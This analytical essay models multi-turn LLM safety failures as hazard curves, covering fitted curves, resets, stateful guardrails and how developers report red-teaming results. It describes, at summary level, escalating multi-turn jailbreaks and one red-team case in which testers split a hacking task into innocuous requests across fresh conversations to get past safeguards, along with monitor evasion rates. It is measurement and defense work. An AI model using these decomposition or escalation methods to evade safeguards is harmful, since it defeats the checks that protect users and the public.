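The closest precedent for this problem is a debate about AI agents that carry out software tasks. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, assembled 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a person. It summarized each agent's performance by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task.

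If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. When he drew exponential curves over METR's log-logistic ones, the exponential curves, which have one fewer parameter, fit better for some agents and worse for others. He presented the constant hazard as a starting assumption and called for a formal comparison.

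People seemed to be an exception to exponential decay. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 6%, but it was above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a k below 1 for every model. In February, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant, because the difference from 1 was significant for every model. k was typically about 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for people. He didn't rely on the better fit alone, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse.

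Hamilton's comparison didn't show which curve was right. The log-logistic fit slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, and concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Dropping the assumption of a constant hazard also shortens the 99% horizon, from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200 for a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6.

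The curve's shape also determines how much a lower hazard lengthens the horizons. If the hazard is constant, halving it doubles every horizon. With a Weibull k of 0.6, halving the hazard at all times multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. In the version of the 2025 essay published by Forethought, Ord added that lowering the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve, but this is true only for a constant hazard.

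METR (2026) made a broader comparison in March. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic model predicted about equally well. The best was a logistic model with the same slope for every agent, which suggests the data were too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about two.

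When a curve has only two parameters, results at one end also affect the fit at the other. METR (2026) warned in January that better performance on long, difficult tasks could lower an agent's estimated 80% horizon. In its March comparison, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow. A judge's false alarms at turn 1 could distort a forecast for turn 100 in the same way.

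#### Does the hazard really fall within a task?

Ord noted in 2025 that differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could cause the hazard to fall across tasks. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works on one task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that under a standard model of differences between tasks, the Weibull shape parameter k fitted across tasks is only a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within a task. In a simulation with a constant hazard (k = 1) within every task, Zhao's Weibull fit across tasks gave a k of 0.53.

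Repeated runs of the same task can provide the missing information. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, and tasks of all lengths have the same mix of hazards. Two independent runs of a ten-minute task should then both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task. In general, if S₂(t) is the chance that both runs succeed,

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where k is now the shape within tasks. Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest agents in METR's older data release, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the task times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest agents showed a clear rise.

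These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a task twice as long behaves like a continuation of the shorter one. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports checking the results personally. The proof that the original curves can't determine k within a task is more reliable than the estimates. Hamilton's fits don't establish Ord's revision, though it may still be right.

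The case is only an analogy for safety, because the event is a failed task rather than an unsafe reply, and the curves compare tasks of different lengths instead of following one run over time. Safety researchers can avoid the second problem by observing the same conversation at turn 10 and again at turn 20.

### A checklist for fitted curves

The hazard at each turn, plotted with its uncertainty and the number of conversations still at risk, is a better test of exponential decay than cumulative failure. A cumulative curve always looks smoother, because each failure counts again at every later turn. This also makes its points strongly correlated, so a high R-squared (the share of variation that a fitted line explains) means little. In the Weibull example above, the hazard falls from 5.5% at turn 1 to 1.4% at turn 10, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithm of survival over those ten turns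 has an R-squared of 0.99. Extended to turn 100, the line predicts 84% cumulative failure, but the true figure is 59%.

Compare curves by likelihood, the probability that each curve gives to the observed failures. With d(t) first failures among n(t) conversations at risk, its logarithm is

ln L = sum over turns of [d(t) × ln h(t) + (n(t) − d(t)) × ln(1 − h(t))]

Each turn contributes only its new failures and the conversations that stayed safe, so no failure is counted twice. Since extra parameters can only improve the fit, the comparison should penalize them. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2m − 2 ln L, where m is the number of parameters, L is the maximized likelihood, and a lower score is better. A threshold curve has three parameters, because the turn where it jumps counts as one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a separate term for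 every step, which allows any shape but requires 20 parameters for 20 steps.

For the 15 conversations in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, AIC (lower is better) is 36.7 for a constant hazard, 28.5 for a Weibull curve with a k of about 0.13, and 41.9 for a separate hazard in each round. The separate hazards fit the data most closely but rank last once AIC penalizes their extra parameters. The Weibull curve's eight-point advantage over the constant hazard is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats the conversations as independent and two of the three first-round failures came from the same request. Removing one of those two conversations reduces the advantage to about five points.

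That result rests on only four failures, so studies should report the number of failures as well as the number of conversations. A thousand conversations with four failures show that failures are rare, but they give almost no information about the shape of the hazard.

It is better to fit a separate curve for each request, or at least to let requests differ, as the Cox model in *Helpful to a Fault* does. Zhao's method also suggests a version of the doubling test that works when requests differ in difficulty. The test uses two independent conversations about each request. If every request has its own constant hazard, the share of pairs in which both conversations survive ten turns should equal the share of single conversations that survive 20 turns.

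The earlier example of easy and hard requests failed the ordinary doubling test, although every request had a constant hazard. It passes this version because both conversations in a pair would survive five turns 88% of the time, which is also how often a single conversation would survive ten. If pairs survived more often than that, the hazard would be rising within at least some requests, and if they survived less often, it would be falling within at least some. Differences between conversations about the same request can still make the result misleading.

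To tell the curves apart, a test needs to hold out later turns as well as other conversations. The test conversations in *Time-To-Inconsistency* covered the same eight rounds as the rest. The Weibull and log-logistic models did almost equally well on them, each ordering 87.4% of pairs correctly by time of failure, but this test can't show which model would be right about round 20. A better test would fit the curves to turns 1 to 25 of a 50-turn experiment and use them to predict failures in turns 26 to 50. The exponential curve through Salmani and Lewis's early replies failed a similar test at reply 51.

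Extrapolating past the last observed turn is unreliable, because a curve that passes a test on turns 26 to 50 could still be wrong about turn 100 if the hazard jumps at turn 60. If a decision requires a forecast anyway, the report should give results under several curves that fit about equally well and include the possibility of a later jump. In the example with 20% failure after ten turns, the forecast for turn 100 would then range from 20% to nearly 100%.

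## What does the shape of the curve change for testing and deployment?

To turn a hazard into an expected number of failures, a company needs to know how long its users' conversations are. Consider a service with one million conversations, of which 95% last 5 turns and 5% last 100. If the hazard is 0.01% at every turn, the expected number of failed conversations is

950,000 × (1 − 0.9999^5) + 50,000 × (1 − 0.9999^100) ≈ 475 + 498

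The long conversations cause about half the failures because they contain about half the turns, 5 million out of 9.75 million.

If the hazard changes with the turn number, failures are no longer proportional to turns. In every case in the table below, the hazard is 0.01% for each of the first five turns and then falls, stays the same or rises.

| Hazard after turn 5 | Short conversations that fail | Long conversations that fail | Share of failures that come after turn 5 |
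|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 475 | 72 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 475 | 498 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 2,344 | 82% |

A five-turn test would give the same result in all three cases, even though the total number of failures ranges from about 550 to 2,800. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 safe turns after turn 5 to show that the later hazard is below 0.01%. That would require 316 conversations of 100 turns, assuming the hazard is the same in all of them.

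The last column matters to a company that can't afford to check every reply with a second model. Checking only the replies after turn 5 would cover about half of all turns in each case. It could catch 82% of failures if the hazard rises, but only 9% if it falls.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends that tests match the length of real use for agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI paused access to one such model after it failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which could make the hazard rise within a run, but it gives no figures.

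### Attack rates don't apply to ordinary users

Suppose a red-teaming test finds a constant hazard of 5% per turn. Applied to all one million conversations, that rate would mean about 265,000 failures. If only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, with the same mix of lengths, attacks would cause about 265. To estimate its total failures, the company would need to know how common attacks are, how long they last and what the hazard is in other conversations, none of which a red-teaming test measures.

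The shape of the curve in testing may not match its shape in deployment either. An attacker may escalate at turn 3 and run out of ideas by turn 15, while someone asking for homework help may ask one risky question at turn 40.

Conley and Chang (2026) warn against this kind of extrapolation in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on 15 commercial models. They chose some of their prompts for their difficulty, so their success rates don't estimate how often failures occur in real use.

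### Resets and caps

A company can cap the length of conversations or reset them by clearing the history and letting the user continue. If the hazard is constant, neither makes any turn safer. If the service ended every conversation at turn 20, expected failures would fall by 41%, from 972 to 575, but the number of turns would also fall by 41%. If users then started new conversations to get the rest of their 100 turns, the failures would return.

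Clearing the conversation history helps if the history makes the hazard rise. In the last row of the table, clearing it every five turns would keep the hazard at 0.01%, and about 498 users with long conversations would see a failure instead of 2,344. In the first row, the hazard falls. If the history causes that fall, the same resets would raise the number of users who see a failure from 72 to about 498. This could happen if refusals make later refusals more likely, because a reset deletes the earlier ones.

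When failures rise because of the user's messages, clearing the history at turn 9 doesn't stop an attacker from escalating at turn 10. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B failed less often without the history but still failed on most requests, which suggests that resets would help only somewhat against their attack.

If the hazard falls only because of selection, the fall gives no reason to avoid resets. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, the pooled hazard drops from 5.2% at turn 1 to 0.2% at turn 10. Resetting the surviving conversations at turn 10 would leave the hazard at about 0.2%, because nearly all of them would still be about hard requests. If the curve instead described each individual conversation, a reset would push the hazard back up to 5.2%.

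Testers can find out which case applies by experiment. They could take simulated conversations that are still safe at turn 10, clear the history in a random half of them, send the same next message in both halves and compare the failure rates. Random assignment gives both halves a similar mix of easy and hard requests, so selection can't explain a large difference.

Resets also have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. The user loses useful context, and the model loses evidence of what the user is trying to do. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on testing a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. External testers split hacking tasks into requests that were each acceptable on their own and never told the model the overall objective. They obtained a working exploit in four of ten such sessions, always with help from a second, weaker model. When a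 request did state the objective, the safeguards blocked it. In one case, the testers spread the work over several fresh conversations, and a reset helps an attacker who works this way.

### Safeguards that follow the whole conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this type of failure conversational risk accumulation. A conversation qualifies if it breaks the rules as a whole, each turn looks low-risk by itself, and a detector that reads the history could notice the problem. A judge that scores each reply separately, as in *ADVERSA*, would record no failure.

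Their framework computes three signals after every turn:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request, using the same cosine formula as *Time-To-Inconsistency*.
- Accumulation tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organization or place. Sensitive facts count for more, and a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts.
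- The compliance trend is the slope of the model's refusals over the last six turns. It rises when refusals become rarer.

After rescaling, the default score is

risk(t) = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance trend

When the score crosses a threshold, Mishra and colleagues recommend first warning the user and asking what they intend. The next steps are to require extra confirmation, switch to a more cautious model and finally end the conversation.

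The weighted sum works poorly. On synthetic eight-turn conversations, it scored a random attack above a random harmless conversation only 60% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. A small neural network that reads the signals turn by turn reached 99%, but only 83% when the researchers paraphrased the template sentences. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 92% on both the original and the paraphrased conversations. On types of attack missing from the training data, the networks often did worse than guessing.

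Mishra and colleagues also tested the network on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all three turns long. It scored 92% at ranking attacks above ordinary chats. But a safeguard needs a threshold, and at the one set on synthetic data, the network caught only 21% of the attacks and flagged four of the ordinary chats (1.8%). At that false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 18,000 conversations for the service with one million, compared with 972 real failures at a constant hazard of 0.01%. So many false alarms are a good reason to start with a warning instead of ending the conversation.

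A safeguard's false alarms add up over a conversation, as a judge's errors do. At a constant rate of 1.8% per three turns, about 45% of harmless 100-turn conversations would trigger at least one. The labeled conversations in these tests have at most eight turns, so they can't show whether the rate stays constant in longer ones. Developers should measure false alarms on harmless conversations as long as the ones they want to protect.

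#### Safety summaries

A new conversation normally starts without the warning signs from earlier ones. In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In principle, such notes could also let a company reset a conversation without losing the warnings.

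The 50% and 16% gains in long single conversations come from the whole update, which also included training. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. A false summary could make the model too cautious in later conversations, although users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without summaries.

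These are the company's own figures, and the announcement gives neither baselines nor conversation lengths. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. As with the training in *SaFeR-Steer*, better overall results don't show whether the hazard changed shape. Only results for each turn could show whether the update removed the weakening that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

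### What developers and testers publish

Cisco's report is an example of endpoint reporting, which gives the final success rate but not when the attacks succeeded. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. For the report, Conley and Chang ran 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut Grok's rate to 43.47%. Conley and Chang break down the results by model, attack strategy and content category, but not by turn.

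A reader can't calculate the hazard per turn from these rates. If 7.89% were the cumulative failure rate at a constant hazard, the hazard would be 1.6% per turn for five-turn conversations and 0.8% for ten-turn conversations. It is also unclear whether the rate is per attack or per conversation, because the report counts about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If the rate is per attack and every Nova 2 Lite conversation contained that many, the share of conversations with at least one success could range from 8%, if the successes were clustered in the same conversations, to 38%, if each was in a different one.

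The rates also don't isolate the effect of the extra turns. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% in the single-turn test to 24.68% in the multi-turn one, but the rate against Nova Lite fell from 63.61% to 28.87%. Cumulative failure couldn't have fallen if the multi-turn attacks had simply continued the single-turn ones, so the two tests must differ in their prompts or in how they count successes. Those differences could also explain part of GPT-5.4's rise. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish results by attack strategy and investigate any model with a gap of more than 15 points between the two tests. Publishing results by turn would make that investigation much easier.

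Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports endpoints. Policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, which is survival at the end of the conversation. The description of the tests doesn't give the number of turns.

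| Claude Opus 5, through the API without a system prompt | Harmless replies to single risky requests | Conversations appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% (± 4) |

If every turn carried the single-request failure rate of 0.72%, survival in the suicide and self-harm tests would take 51 turns to fall to 69%. For it to fall that far in ten turns, the failure rate would have to be about 3.6% per turn. For child safety, the single-request failure rate is too close to zero to compound to 14% over a few dozen turns. But these gaps don't show that the model gets worse as a conversation continues, because the simulated user is designed to steer it towards harm and the single-request and multi-turn tests use different grading. In one child-safety example, the model gave too much detail at first and refused in later turns, once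 the bad intent had become clearer.

The card also shows a remedy that doesn't require shorter conversations. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the multi-turn score for suicide and self-harm rose from 69% to 90%. The prompt applies at every turn, so it could help whether or not the hazard changes as a conversation goes on.

Other developer documents describe timing or context in words. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes safer behavior in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. Reporting the hazard at each turn would show how large these improvements are and when in a conversation they occur.

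### The minimum a report should contain

For readers to calculate the hazard, a report needs to give three counts for each turn: how many conversations reached it with no earlier unsafe reply, how many of those had their first unsafe reply there, and how many ended there without one. Readers can also use these counts to calculate survival and compare how well different curves fit.

One row per conversation would be better still:

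| Request | Conversation | Last turn observed without an earlier failure | Unsafe reply at that turn? | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | yes | first failure |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | no | turn limit |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | no | attacker gave up |

The request numbers let readers resample whole requests, fit a model that allows requests to differ in difficulty, and test pairs of conversations about the same request. Developers could publish such a table even when they withhold the conversations. If testers continue after the first failure, they should add the later labels, which Jamil and Schmitt's published counts include.

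Along with the numbers, the report should state the turn limit, whether the attacker knew it, whether the history carried over, and how the testers counted retries. In Anthropic's tests of its cyber safeguards, for example, an automated attacker has 400 calls and can rewind to an earlier state, so it can make far more attempts than there are turns in any one conversation. The report should also give the judge's error rates for early and late turns, measured against human labels.

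To estimate failures in ordinary use, readers also need the distribution of conversation lengths on the service and a hazard measured on conversations like those its users have.
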